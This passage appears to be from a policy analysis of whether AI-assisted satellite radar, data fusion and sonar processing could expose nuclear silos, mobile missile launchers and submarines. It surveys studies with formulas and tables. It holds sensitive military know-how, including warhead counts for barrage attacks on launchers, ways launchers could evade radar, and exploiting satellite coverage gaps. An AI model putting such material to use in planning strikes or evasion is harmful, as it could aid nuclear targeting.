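Air bases are well suited to automated monitoring. Morić and Korda give the example of Dyagilevo air base in Russia's Ryazan region, which the radar satellite TerraSAR-X imaged in 2020. Software detected the aircraft in the images, distinguished airplanes from helicopters, classified them and counted them. It could also compare successive passes to show which objects had moved.

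Conditions at Dyagilevo favored the software because the aircraft were parked in the open at a known location, and metal objects stand out on radar. The demonstration at this one base shows that the method can work, but tests at many bases in different seasons would be needed to learn how often it miscounts or confuses one type of bomber with another.

Analysts can also use radar to point high-resolution cameras where they are most useful, a step known as cueing. Morić and Korda propose a system in which radar satellites watch an air base in all weather and software picks out the bombers. When the sky clears, the system would direct a high-resolution optical satellite at those aircraft to identify them individually.

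The simplest way to detect change is to compare an earlier picture with a later one. Coherent change detection, which uses radar, is more sensitive. A radar satellite records the strength of each echo and its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. Phase depends on the distance the wave has traveled, so it changes with movements much too small to see in the image.

A patch of ground contains many stones, ruts and clods, and their radar echoes combine into a pattern. The pattern repeats if the satellite passes again on nearly the same path and nothing has moved, but a truck driving across the patch shifts the stones and soil and changes the pattern. With a radar wavelength of 3 centimeters, a stone that moves 7.5 millimeters toward the satellite shortens the wave's round trip by 15 millimeters, or half a wavelength, which puts the stone's echo completely out of step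 with the earlier one.

Software measures how well the two patterns match by calculating their coherence:

γ = |Σ a·b*| / √(Σ|a|² · Σ|b|²)

Here a and b are the echoes from the two passes, as complex numbers that contain strength and phase. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the pixels in a small patch. Coherence is 1 if the patterns match perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. On a coherence map, undisturbed ground appears white and vehicle tracks show up as dark lines.

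Satellites can detect a vehicle's tracks after it has gone. Morić and Korda show tracks that military vehicles left over a few days in fields near a base at Yelnya, in western Russia, before the invasion of Ukraine. In another example, compacted sand at an electrical substation in Alberta recorded disturbances especially clearly. Other surfaces are less helpful because rain, snow and growing plants also change the pattern. Tracks show that a vehicle passed, but not whether it was a missile launcher.

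The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, already uses long series of radar images to look for undisclosed activity between observations. Morić and Korda suggest that AI could do something similar at warhead storage sites by learning the normal pattern of disturbance and alerting analysts to departures from it. They acknowledge that today's satellites are unlikely to regularly catch the convoys themselves.

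### How analysts found China's silo fields

Human analysts made the best-known discovery of nuclear forces in commercial satellite images. In the summer of 2021, several teams outside the intelligence agencies disclosed hundreds of new missile silos under construction in northern China. The Washington Post reported the first field, of more than 100 silos, on June 30. Korda and Hans Kristensen, also of the Federation of American Scientists, published the second on July 26, and Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute described a third on August 12.

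Silos are hard to hide while they are being built. A Minuteman silo is about 24 meters deep and nearly 8 meters wide, so building one requires digging out some 1,100 cubic meters of earth, as well as roads and heavy equipment. States usually build silos in groups, far from cities, and the designs are similar across countries. Analysts also had a recent Chinese example for comparison, because Kristensen had published images of a new silo at the Jilantai training area in 2019.

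Morić and Korda credit the discovery of the silos to imagery analysts and do not mention AI. They add that the US government probably already knew about many of them. The analysts needed frequent images, knowledge of what a silo under construction looks like, and time, which they had because construction was slow. An AI detector might have pointed them to the right part of the desert sooner, but someone would still have had to work out what the holes were for.

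Researchers are now trying to automate some of that interpretation. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has funded a program to find construction sites around the world and track their progress. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) build on its data in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*. They are training a model to answer ordinary-language questions about dated satellite images, such as whether a site is still being cleared or what a finished building is probably for.

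The team turned 21,837 images into about 2.3 million examples that compare one date with another. The larger number overstates the variety in the data, because the same images appear in many pairs. The team has not yet reported how accurate the model is. The images come from the European satellite Sentinel-2, whose resolution is 10 meters at best. That resolution is enough to follow the construction of a silo field, but a 20-meter launcher would be only about two pixels long.

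Ramirez and colleagues had earlier trained a similar model on radar images of military vehicles. It learned to name the type of vehicle and describe its features, but sometimes made up details. A later version that could look up similar images also estimated weight, dimensions and weapons. Both versions used close-up images of single vehicles from an old US collection, so they tested recognition but not the harder job of finding a vehicle in a large landscape.

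This evidence doesn't show how well the strongest current models, or AI agents that can order images and consult other records, would monitor real nuclear sites. Intelligence agencies have the best images and the most reason to test this, but they also have good reason to keep the results secret. *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (Kallenborn, 2019) points out that a rival that knew what the agencies could see would change its behavior.

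### Deciding what an object is

Even experienced people misread satellite images. Zegart describes a suspected uranium enrichment plant in Syria that turned out to be a textile factory, and a possible reactor foundation in Iran that belonged to a hotel. An Israeli television report mistook a large elevator for an Iranian rocket. In each case people misinterpreted something that was really there, so a better detector would not have helped.

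Analysts correct such mistakes with other evidence. In 2015 an Iranian opposition group claimed that the company Matiran was hiding an enrichment plant beneath its office in Tehran. A team led by Jeffrey Lewis disproved the claim within a week. Satellite images showed no unusual construction and none of the ventilation or electrical equipment such a plant needs. The group's photograph of a lead-lined door came from a commercial website. The team also used social media to find someone who had visited the building and could confirm that the company made secure documents.

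Much of that work was searching and cross-checking text, photographs and location data. Zegart expects machine learning to speed up searches of trade documents and photo metadata, which records when and how a picture was taken. This may matter as much as better image detectors, because an unexplained shipment or a revealing photograph can help analysts decide where to look.

Human review also has weaknesses. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn of automation bias, in which people surrender their judgment to a machine. Reviewers can also wrongly overrule the machine, as the Missouri beginner did by rejecting real sites. Marcum and colleagues observe that people who review images rapidly tend to start repeating the same keystroke, and they included a button for going back.

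### Limits and partial remedies

Detectors learn from examples, and there are far fewer public images of mobile missile launchers than of ordinary trucks. Kallenborn accepts that this is a problem but argues that governments can reduce it by gathering their own images, for instance with drones near bases. The Missouri search also shows that 94 examples can be enough to train a useful detector. But rotating and shifting old pictures to make more examples cannot show a network a new type of launcher or one under a camouflage net.

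Synthetic data can fill some of the gap. Ramirez and colleagues describe a method that uses three-dimensional models of vehicles to simulate radar images and adjusts for the differences between simulated and real ones. This could let a network train on a vehicle without real radar images of it, although the simulation still requires knowing roughly what the vehicle looks like.

Unfamiliar terrain is another difficulty. The Missouri team's network averaged 98.2% accuracy in tests when trained only on Chinese sites. A version trained on sites around the world averaged 96.4%, even though it had more than 20 times as many examples. Training a separate detector for each region seems to help, if the region has enough known sites to learn from. The China network also flagged a semicircular site unlike any other Chinese site in the team's collection, so an unusual layout does not always prevent detection.

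Test results can also be a poor guide to performance in the field. In tests, the China network wrongly flagged 1.6% of pictures without a site. At that rate it would have produced about 315,000 false alarms in the real search, but it flagged fewer than 10,000 windows in all. Elsewhere a detector could perform worse than it did in tests, so a government would want to test it on the actual terrain before relying on it.

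Radar works through the cloud that blocks optical satellites, but radar images look very different from photographs, and a network trained on one cannot simply be used on the other. Training data for radar is improving, and one recent dataset contains more than a million radar image-text pairs. Researchers have also adapted ship detectors to work on optical images partly obscured by cloud.

Mobile launchers are harder to detect under a roof. Russia and China usually keep theirs in garages when not on patrol, and neither optical nor ordinary radar images show whether a garage is occupied. Analysts can look for tracks at the door, support vehicles outside and changes in routine. Combining these signs makes an estimate more reliable, but a launcher that stays indoors leaves few of them, and its owner can fake them.

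Tunnels hide even more, although digging them can leave traces. If the ground above a tunnel sinks evenly, the radar echoes remain coherent but their phase shifts, and analysts can use a long series of images to measure the movement to within millimeters. These measurements can reveal digging but not what the tunnel later contains.

Analysts sometimes need a tip from another source to know which satellite images to examine. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, the same one that later made the false claim about Matiran, disclosed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security then found images of the site that were already available in archives, and concluded that it was an underground enrichment plant designed for tens of thousands of centrifuges.

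## Could AI-assisted surveillance make mobile missiles vulnerable?

Mobile missile launchers are easier to find than they used to be. But to disarm a country, an attacker has to know where nearly all of its launchers are at the same moment and hit them before they move. Published studies suggest this is still very hard against a large force spread across Russia or China. It is easier against a few launchers in a small country, or against launchers that stay in their garrisons.

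### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

A launcher can keep driving while a satellite sends down an image of it, software and analysts examine the image, commanders decide what to do, and a weapon flies to the target. Suppose the launcher travels at 40 kilometers an hour and a satellite passes every 24 minutes. By the next pass, the launcher may be anywhere within 16 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 800 square kilometers. If the attacker fires as soon as it sees the launcher and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher may be anywhere within 20 kilometers of where it was seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers.

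The delays add up, and the area grows with the square of the total time. An attacker who fires at the end of a 24-minute gap, with a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive, has to allow for 54 minutes of driving. That gives a radius of 36 kilometers and an area of about 4,070 square kilometers, more than three times the area for the flight alone.

More satellites and faster software can shorten the time between sightings, but not a ballistic missile's flight time. Correcting the missile's aim in flight is also difficult. Press explains that US nuclear weapons generally do not rely on outside signals for guidance, partly because an enemy could use such a link to interfere with them. A conventional weapon that homes in on a moving vehicle would avoid this problem, but it would need to be near the target when the order to strike came.

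### How many warheads would a barrage need?

An attacker who knows roughly where a launcher is can try to destroy everything in the area. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calculated what this would take against the DF-31, a Chinese intercontinental missile carried by truck. Li assumed the launcher would stay on the roads, so the attacker could ignore the land between them.

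If the launcher can travel a distance R, the number of warheads needed is roughly:

n = ρπR² / 2r

Here ρ is the length of road per square kilometer and r is the distance within which one warhead destroys a launcher. China then averaged about 0.17 kilometers of standard road per square kilometer. For a 100-kiloton warhead and a typical road-mobile missile, Li took a lethal radius of 2.875 kilometers from a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group. Each warhead therefore covers 5.75 kilometers of road.

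After a 30-minute flight, the circle is 1,260 square kilometers and contains about 214 kilometers of road, which 37 warheads could cover. If the roads were so dense that the attacker had to cover the whole circle, it would take 76 warheads by Li's other formula, πR² / 2r². This formula counts only 2r² of ground per warhead because circular blasts have to overlap to leave no gaps.

The table applies Li's formulas to a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour. The 14-minute row is Li's own case, a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometers away.

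| Time since last sighting | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads to cover the roads | Warheads to cover the whole area | Warheads for the roads around 20 launchers | Warheads for the roads around 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 270 sq km | 8 | 16 | 160 | 800 |
| 24 minutes | 800 sq km | 24 | 49 | 480 | 2,400 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 sq km | 37 | 76 | 740 | 3,700 |
| 54 minutes | 4,070 sq km | 120 | 246 | 2,400 | 12,000 |

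With the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed, an attacker could cover the roads around 20 launchers half an hour after seeing them, but not around 100. A launcher's speed matters as much as the time since it was seen. Li found that two warheads would be enough after 14 minutes if the launcher moved at 20 kilometers an hour, China's speed limit for the lowest grade of road in hilly country. The attacker would need 40 if the launcher moved at 90 kilometers an hour, which would be technically difficult for such a heavy vehicle.

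These figures assume that the launchers start far apart. Ten launchers that left the same garrison half an hour ago are all inside one circle, so 37 warheads could cover the roads around all ten. The circles are also somewhat too large, because roads bend, so a launcher that drives 20 kilometers rarely ends up 20 kilometers from where it started.

Li concluded that China could not protect a force of 20 DF-31s by moving them if the United States knew where each one started. In the worst case for the attacker, destroying them would have taken 80 warheads per launcher, or 1,600 in total, and the United States had 1,632 warheads of the relevant type on its submarine missiles.

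### Can radar satellites keep launchers in view?

Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known argument that mobile launchers are losing their protection in *The New Era of Counterforce*. They tested it by mapping how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could cover, and concluded that the country's mobile missiles were vulnerable to detection and then to attack. North Korea's small size makes the attacker's task easier. Ludvik (2017) pointed out in *Article Review 88* that Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that their results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

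A sensor that can see nearly every road at some point in an hour may still lose track of a launcher that moves between observations. A research proposal published as the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) makes this criticism of Lieber and Press. The 21 radar satellites in their analysis left significant gaps in coverage, and the proposal argues that regular gaps of tens of minutes would be enough to defeat tracking.

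Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher's crew can work out when none will be overhead, drive during the gap and hide before the next pass. This does not require a large intelligence service. Arms Control Wonk's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* describes a program that used public data and simulation software to calculate when commercial optical satellites could see the North Korean port of Sinpo. North Korea tested several submarine missiles in 2015 and 2016, yet commercial satellites captured very few images of the preparations. The program's creator wondered whether North Korea was using the gaps or there were just too few images.

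Repeated gaps make the attacker's problem much worse. If a launcher drives through five successive 24-minute gaps, always in the same direction, and hides between them, it may end up 80 kilometers away. The circle is then about 20,000 square kilometers, and covering the roads inside it would take nearly 600 warheads for this one launcher.

However, an attacker who knows every tunnel and garage within 80 kilometers where the launcher could hide could target those and ignore the roads. The launcher therefore needs many possible shelters, or ordinary-looking ones that the attacker has not identified.

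An attacker also has to track the whole force for days or weeks, because some launchers will be out of sight whenever it is deciding whether to attack. In Li's model, each satellite watches a given point for about 13 minutes before another takes over, which means about 111 handovers a day. If each handover succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the attacker cannot find a launcher again after losing it, the attacker has a 90% chance of still tracking one launcher after a day, but only an 11% chance of still tracking every launcher in a force of 20.

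An attacker can improve these odds by choosing when to strike. Suppose it knows the position of each launcher 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will know all 20 positions about 12% of the time and could wait for such a moment. If there were 100 launchers, it would almost never know every position at once. The attacker must also know how many launchers there are, or it can't tell whether it has found them all.

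### Ways to hide from radar

Li examined a US plan for 21 radar satellites, orbiting at 1,000 kilometers, that would have tracked vehicles with moving-target radar. Such radar detects only movement toward or away from the satellite, so it cannot detect a stationary launcher and has trouble with one driving across its line of sight.

A launcher moving at 20 kilometers an hour on a straight road could disappear in this way for 36 to 100 seconds and travel a few hundred meters. If it turned at a busy intersection during that time, the radar might not be able to tell it from other vehicles when it reappeared. A crew that knew the satellite's path precisely could in theory choose a winding route and stay invisible for the full 13 minutes, though Li did not think China could reliably do this at the time.

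Buildings, hills and trees block radar too. On a street lined with three-story buildings, a launcher driving close to one side would be visible only when the satellite was more than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar could not use angles above 70 degrees, because the ground almost directly below reflects too strongly. Li estimated that the satellite would have less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the launcher, and almost no chance on a road with trees along both sides.

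The owner can also make the launcher reflect less radar. A box with flat, slightly tilted sides would send most of the signal away from the satellite. Because a truck does not have to fly, its designers can choose almost any shape, unlike the designers of a stealth aircraft. A weaker reflection shortens the range at which each satellite can detect the launcher, and Li calculated how many more satellites would be needed to compensate.

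| Radar reflection of the launcher | Satellites needed |
|---|---|
| 10 square meters (no special cover) | 21 |
| 2 square meters | 50 |
| 0.2 square meters | 200 |
| 0.01 square meters (theoretical limit) | 2,139 |

Mobile missiles are easier to hide on public roads, where there is more traffic. Li estimated the DF-31's dimensions from photographs and calculated that the loaded launcher weighed about 55.7 metric tons, just under the Chinese road limit of 56.1. China may have accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to make the missile light enough for these roads.

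A launcher can also be disguised. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked like a common semi-truck. Fetter and Sankaran write that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other semi-trucks on Soviet highways. Decoys instead give the attacker too many targets. If the attacker cannot tell a single decoy from a single real launcher and has to cover the roads around both, it needs 74 warheads instead of the 37 in the earlier example.

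Thomas MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, combined these problems in a set of simulations. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and used randomized trials to estimate how well each would detect launchers. The model then calculated how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position grew, and covered the area where the launcher could be with warheads. Tracking launchers well enough to attack them required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat such a system.

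Li and MacDonald therefore agree about radar but have different concerns. Li doubted that 20 Chinese launchers could survive if the United States located them. MacDonald thought it unlikely that radar satellites would locate enough launchers to upset the nuclear balance. Both can be right, because launchers that are easy to destroy once found may still be hard to find.

### Cheaper satellites

MacDonald's cost estimate is the most outdated part of the thesis. The estimate was a few hundred billion dollars for about 50 satellites, or several billion dollars each, including operating costs. By late 2024, according to Fetter and Sankaran, the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million each and had a resolution as fine as 25 centimeters. At least four other companies planned constellations at under $15 million per satellite. Canada's RADARSAT-1,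 launched in 1995, cost about $840 million to build in 2022 dollars, and its best resolution was 8 meters.

The new satellites are much less powerful than those in the older studies, so their prices are not directly comparable. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office considered 21 large military radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. Each could have surveyed about a hundred times as much ground as one of today's small satellites. Matching that capacity would take around 2,100 small satellites, which at ICEYE's prices would cost roughly $10 billion to $20 billion, excluding launch.

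Even the 21 large satellites would have had trouble tracking launchers. They could have taken images at one-meter resolution of a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. In moving-target mode, they could have watched fairly fast vehicles 40% to 67% of the time, under the most optimistic assumptions. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage. Such numbers are now plausible, since SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 working communication satellites in April 2024.

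A constellation of that size would remove the predictable gaps that launcher crews could use. It would also weaken some of the tricks Li described, because another satellite could often see behind the building or view the launcher from an angle at which it was moving toward the radar. Li recognized this in 2007 and named larger constellations as a possible U.S. response, but considered them too expensive.

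Moving-target radar is harder to shrink than ordinary imaging radar. A satellite travels at several kilometers a second, which shifts the frequency of every echo, and a slow truck adds only a tiny extra shift. Canada's RADARSAT-2 has still detected passenger vehicles from orbit, including some moving as slowly as 8 kilometers an hour. How much ground a radar can search for moving vehicles depends on its power multiplied by the area of its antenna. By this measure, an ICEYE satellite has about a tenth of the capacity of RADARSAT-2.

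Several of MacDonald's other premises still hold in 2026. A satellite in low orbit covers only part of the Earth at a time, so continuous tracking takes a large number of them. Radar can't penetrate a tunnel roof, and a missile's owner can use jammers and decoys. The countermeasures are probably still cheap compared with the satellites, although the cost difference has narrowed.

The assumption that states will operate their launchers well deserves more doubt. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, criticized other scholars for implicitly assuming that states would operate their missiles poorly, and argued that simple changes in operations would keep them survivable. That shows what a competent force could do, but a real force may keep its launchers in garrison because moving them is expensive, or because leaders worry about accidents and losing control of the weapons.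 Its crews may also make mistakes that a simulation leaves out.

### Drones, ground sensors and AI

Aircraft and drones can also search for launchers with radar. They fly much closer to the ground than satellites, so their radar needs less power, and a long-endurance drone can watch the same area for hours. But they can't fly over another country's territory in peacetime without permission, and air defenses could shoot them down in a war. Press describes drones circling just outside enemy airspace, which could see some way into North Korea but would be of little use against launchers in central China or Siberia.

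Ground sensors can detect some of what aircraft miss. Press says sensors hidden near important sites can use vibrations, sound and radiation to identify vehicles and sometimes their cargo. But someone has to put them there, and they detect only what passes nearby. They may be most useful for showing that a launcher has left its base, after which other sensors would have to follow it.

AI could matter most in combining all this information. Bracken (2020), a political scientist, expects in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that tracking will improve through many kinds of contact with the same target, including drone video, phone tracking, security cameras and hacked computers. Bracken does not think that satellites, drones or any other single technology would be enough. AI would direct the sensors, pick out the targets in the data and send the results to the weapons.

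For example, radar might detect a large vehicle leaving a garrison at night. An hour later, an intercepted radio signal might locate a military unit 30 kilometers to the east, and at dawn an optical satellite might photograph a covered truck near a forest. Software could estimate the probability that all three observations involve the same launcher. Without the first two, analysts would have little reason to single out that truck from thousands of others.

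AI can also use searches that find nothing to narrow down a launcher's location. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be on any of ten roads. Sensors search six of them, with a 90% chance of spotting a launcher on any road they search, and see nothing. The launcher now has an 87% chance of being on one of the other four. If the roads are equally long, the attacker could target only those four and use 60% fewer warheads. Against 20 launchers, though, doing this for each one would give the attacker only about a 6% chance of hitting them all.

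A program trained on years of surveillance of a launcher force could get better at finding launchers by learning which routes and shelters the crews prefer. This is a strong reason to take AI seriously, because people find it hard to move at random and military units tend to follow routines. A state would therefore have a strong reason to change those routines before a war. Fetter and Sankaran note that a state may never practice its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, which would leave the attacker unsure whether its software would still work. The attacker would have little chance to retrain the software in the days before a nuclear attack.

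Companies are already selling related tools. Defense Daily's *Korean Satellite Analytics Company Launches Program Aimed At North Korean Ballistic Missiles* reports that the South Korean company SI Analytics is using AI to search optical satellite images for unusual activity in areas where North Korea operates mobile missiles. The company describes the detection as near real time. But optical imaging requires daylight and clear skies, and detecting unusual activity at a base is much less than continuously tracking every launcher.

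An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, goes much further, presenting radar, optical satellites and AI as an integrated targeting system capable of "constant almost real-time global surveillance". That claim is hard to reconcile with Fetter and Sankaran's estimate that persistent radar coverage would need hundreds or thousands of small satellites, and the article does not address launchers under a roof.

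Jeffrey Lewis, the nonproliferation expert whose team investigated the supposed Iranian enrichment plant, questioned in 2017 whether the United States could reliably combine so much data and get it to commanders in time to act. He also expected North Korea to develop countermeasures, saying "They're not idiots", according to Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017). AI has since improved the sorting and combining of information most, which weakens his doubt about handling the data more than his point about countermeasures.

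Press is more confident than Lewis that states hunting for mobile missiles will gain, because AI should get better at detecting subtle patterns as it trains on more data about launchers. There is a dispute over whether states can use AI equally well to deceive these systems. But Press observes that even the skeptics accept that operators will be less confident that their forces would survive. That doubt could affect a government's behavior before anyone knows whether tracking works.

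### Russia, China and North Korea

Russia is the hardest of the three countries to disarm in this way. Most of its roughly 17 million square kilometers of territory is far from any border where a drone could loiter. Its force is also large enough that destroying it once dispersed would take a very large barrage. With 100 launchers on the road and a 30-minute missile flight, an attacker would need about 3,700 warheads at Li's road density, in addition to any assigned to Russian silos. It would need fewer where Russian roads are sparser than that.

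Russia's mobile missiles are most vulnerable at their garrisons. Launchers parked in known garages are fixed targets, and a single warhead could destroy several. The number of launchers away from base on an ordinary day therefore matters more than the total Russia owns. In a crisis Russia could send out the rest, but the United States might see the preparations.

China has almost ten million square kilometers to hide missiles in, but its mobile force started very small. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, the political scientist Christopher Clary calls the DF-31, which entered service in the late 2000s, arguably China's first truly survivable weapon. Clary says China had so few at first that a single lapse in hiding them could have put its deterrent at risk. China now has far more than the 20 launchers in Li's study, and its new silos would absorb many of an attacker's warheads.

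Li recommended that China occasionally move a few launchers in peacetime, choosing cloudy weather and good routes, and hide them somewhere new. They would travel without warheads, which small vehicles would deliver later if necessary. Keeping the warheads separate reduces the risk of an accident and avoids alarming anyone, but the missiles then depend on warheads arriving from storage sites that an attacker may know about. Li argued that if Chinese leaders came to believe the United States could track their launchers, they might put the warheads on the missiles permanently.

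North Korea is in the weakest position. It covers about 120,000 square kilometers, around 1% of China's area, and South Korean and US sensors can watch it from nearby. It relies heavily on tunnels. KETR (2018), a US radio station, reported on a base 85 miles from Seoul with underground shelters for trucks that carry missiles, probably shorter-range ones. Beyond Parallel, a research project on Korea, describes a hardened drive-through structure and a probable underground facility at another missile base, Sangnam-ni.

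Tunnels conceal how many launchers are inside but not where the entrances are, so an attacker could try to trap the launchers by destroying the entrances. Leaving early would be safer, but the launchers would then be on a small road network under close surveillance. Bracken says that no country has fully dispersed its mobile missiles from their peacetime locations, and warns that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack the missiles were dispersed to survive.

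North Korea benefits from uncertainty about the size of its force. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) reports that 16 launchers for intercontinental missiles appeared together in a 2023 parade. In May 2024, state media showed 19 launchers for the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 under construction at a factory. These were probably additional to the ones in the parade, but analysts can't rule out that they have counted some launchers twice, so an attacker who found 19 would not know whether there were more.

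A barrage against North Korea's mobile launchers would be possible but enormous. If 19 launchers had each been moving for 30 minutes, the areas they could have reached would total about 24,000 square kilometers, or a fifth of North Korea, assuming no overlap. Covering the roads in those areas would take about 700 warheads if the roads were as dense as China's average. The United States has that many, but it would be setting off hundreds of nuclear explosions next to South Korea, its ally, and could still miss a launcher it had never counted.

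## Could AI make missile submarines detectable?

AI will probably make missile submarines somewhat easier to detect, but published studies suggest that no country will be able to find a large fleet in the open ocean within the next two decades. Submarine detection relies mostly on sound, and software can extract only limited information from a faint signal in a noisy sea. The risk is greater for countries that have a single boat on patrol.

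### How passive sonar works

Passive sonar listens without sending out a signal of its own. Navies place hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on the seabed, on submarines' hulls and on long cables towed behind ships. The hydrophones pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller, and the sonar equation describes when that noise is strong enough to detect:

SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

The source level (SL) is how loud the submarine is, and the transmission loss (TL) is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones. The noise level (NL) is the level of background sound from ships, waves and marine life. Array gain (AG) is the improvement from combining many hydrophones, which favors sound from one direction over noise from other directions. The detection threshold (DT) is how far the signal must stand out from the noise before an operator or program decides that a submarine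 is there.

Noise levels, array gain and the detection threshold are all measured in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels means ten times the power and 3 decibels about twice. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) quotes a Chinese publication that put the noise of China's Jin-class missile submarine at 120 decibels. Suppose the background noise is 60 decibels, the array gain is 25 and the threshold is 5. The submarine's sound can then lose 120 − 60 + 25 − 5 = 80 decibels before it reaches the hydrophones and still be detectable. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions, it loses about 20 log₁₀(r) decibels, where r is the distance in meters, so the hydrophones can detect the submarine up to 10 kilometers away.

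A sonar searching a large area decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether it has detected a target. Operators could lower the detection threshold to pick up fainter submarines, but they would get more false alarms, as in a satellite search for rare objects.

### What better processing can buy

AI can improve only the last two terms of the equation, because it can't make a submarine louder or the sea quieter. A trained network might recognize the faint rhythm of a submarine's pump beneath the noise of passing ships, which would let operators lower the threshold without causing more false alarms. It might also combine the hydrophones' signals more effectively.

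How much a gain extends detection range depends on how the sound spreads. In deep open water, sound spreads roughly like a growing sphere, and a gain of G decibels multiplies the range by 10^(G/20). Where the surface and the seabed trap the sound, it spreads more like a growing cylinder, and the same gain multiplies the range by 10^(G/10). A gain of 3 decibels therefore multiplies the range by about 1.4 in deep open water, which doubles the area covered, and by about 2 where the sound is trapped, which quadruples it.

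The table starts from a range of 10 kilometers and shows how many fixed sensors are needed to cover 10 million square kilometers of ocean. The counts don't account for overlap between sensors or for the sound that seawater absorbs, so they are too low, especially at long range.

| Processing gain | Range, spherical spreading | Sensors needed | Range, cylindrical spreading | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
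| None | 10 km | 32,000 | 10 km | 32,000 |
| 3 decibels | 14 km | 16,000 | 20 km | 8,000 |
| 6 decibels | 20 km | 8,000 | 40 km | 2,000 |
| 10 decibels | 32 km | 3,200 | 100 km | 320 |

US missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, according to Stefanick, so even a 6-decibel gain would leave an attacker needing thousands of sensors. A moving hunter benefits less than a fixed network. The width of the strip it searches grows with its detection range, so a 3-decibel gain shortens the search by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

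Still, 3 decibels would be a useful gain from a software update. Under ideal conditions, a navy would have to double the number of hydrophones in an array to get the same gain from hardware. Listening for longer also helps, but a simple broadband noise detector needs four times the listening time to gain 3 decibels, and the submarine may have moved by then. The submarine's owner can cancel the gain by making the boat 3 decibels quieter.

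Differences in the ocean itself can be much larger than this. Near the Chinese island of Hainan, transmission loss can change by 20 to 30 decibels with a small change in direction. Background noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. Software that predicted these conditions could help hunters decide where to listen, but it could also help submarine commanders decide where to hide.

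A Chinese study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away US systems could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, between Okinawa and Miyako Island. Broadband detection uses the submarine's overall noise, and narrowband detection uses the steady tones from its machinery.

| US system and method | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed array, broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
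| Towed array, narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Large seabed array, broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Large seabed array, narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

A missile submarine can patrol slowly, so the lower ranges matter most. In 2009 two missile submarines, the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic. The collision suggests how quiet such boats are, though it does not prove that a determined search would have missed them.

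### Quantum sensors, wakes and louder sonar

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, published in *International Security* in August 2026, Eli Sanchez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the technologies that analysts most often expect to expose submarines. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that its advances are evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

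The other technologies fail for different reasons. In an MIT talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez explained that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the current technical limits on detection. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

Quantum sensors could measure the slight distortion that a steel submarine causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Existing magnetic sensors can detect a submarine at about a kilometer, and some advocates claim that quantum versions could reach 6 kilometers. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at 6 kilometers it is 216 times weaker than at one. A more sensitive instrument also picks up more natural magnetic variation and is easier to fool with decoys. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, Rand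 (2025) expected quantum sensing to bring gradual rather than revolutionary improvements over the next ten years.

Even a sensor with a 6-kilometer range would cover only 113 square kilometers, so covering 10 million square kilometers of ocean would take nearly 90,000 of them.

Satellites might detect a submarine by its wake. A moving submarine disturbs the water behind it, and the disturbance can spread to the surface and change how the water there reflects radar. The United States and the Soviet Union worked hard on this idea from the 1970s. Stefanick quotes a Chinese simulation in which radar could sometimes identify a wake. The chance fell dramatically when the wind was strong or the submarine was slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are usually both.

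Another proposal is lidar, which sends laser pulses into the water and measures the light that returns. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 kilometers a second. To hit a submarine 10 meters wide with three pulses, the satellite would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule per pulse, the laser would need about 2 kilowatts of power, compared with roughly 10 kilowatts for the smallest laser weapons. If the beam lit a strip 10 meters wide, the satellite would search only about 250 square kilometers an hour, and a single pass over 10 million square kilometers would take more than four years. Clouds also block the laser, and they cover between 50% and nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

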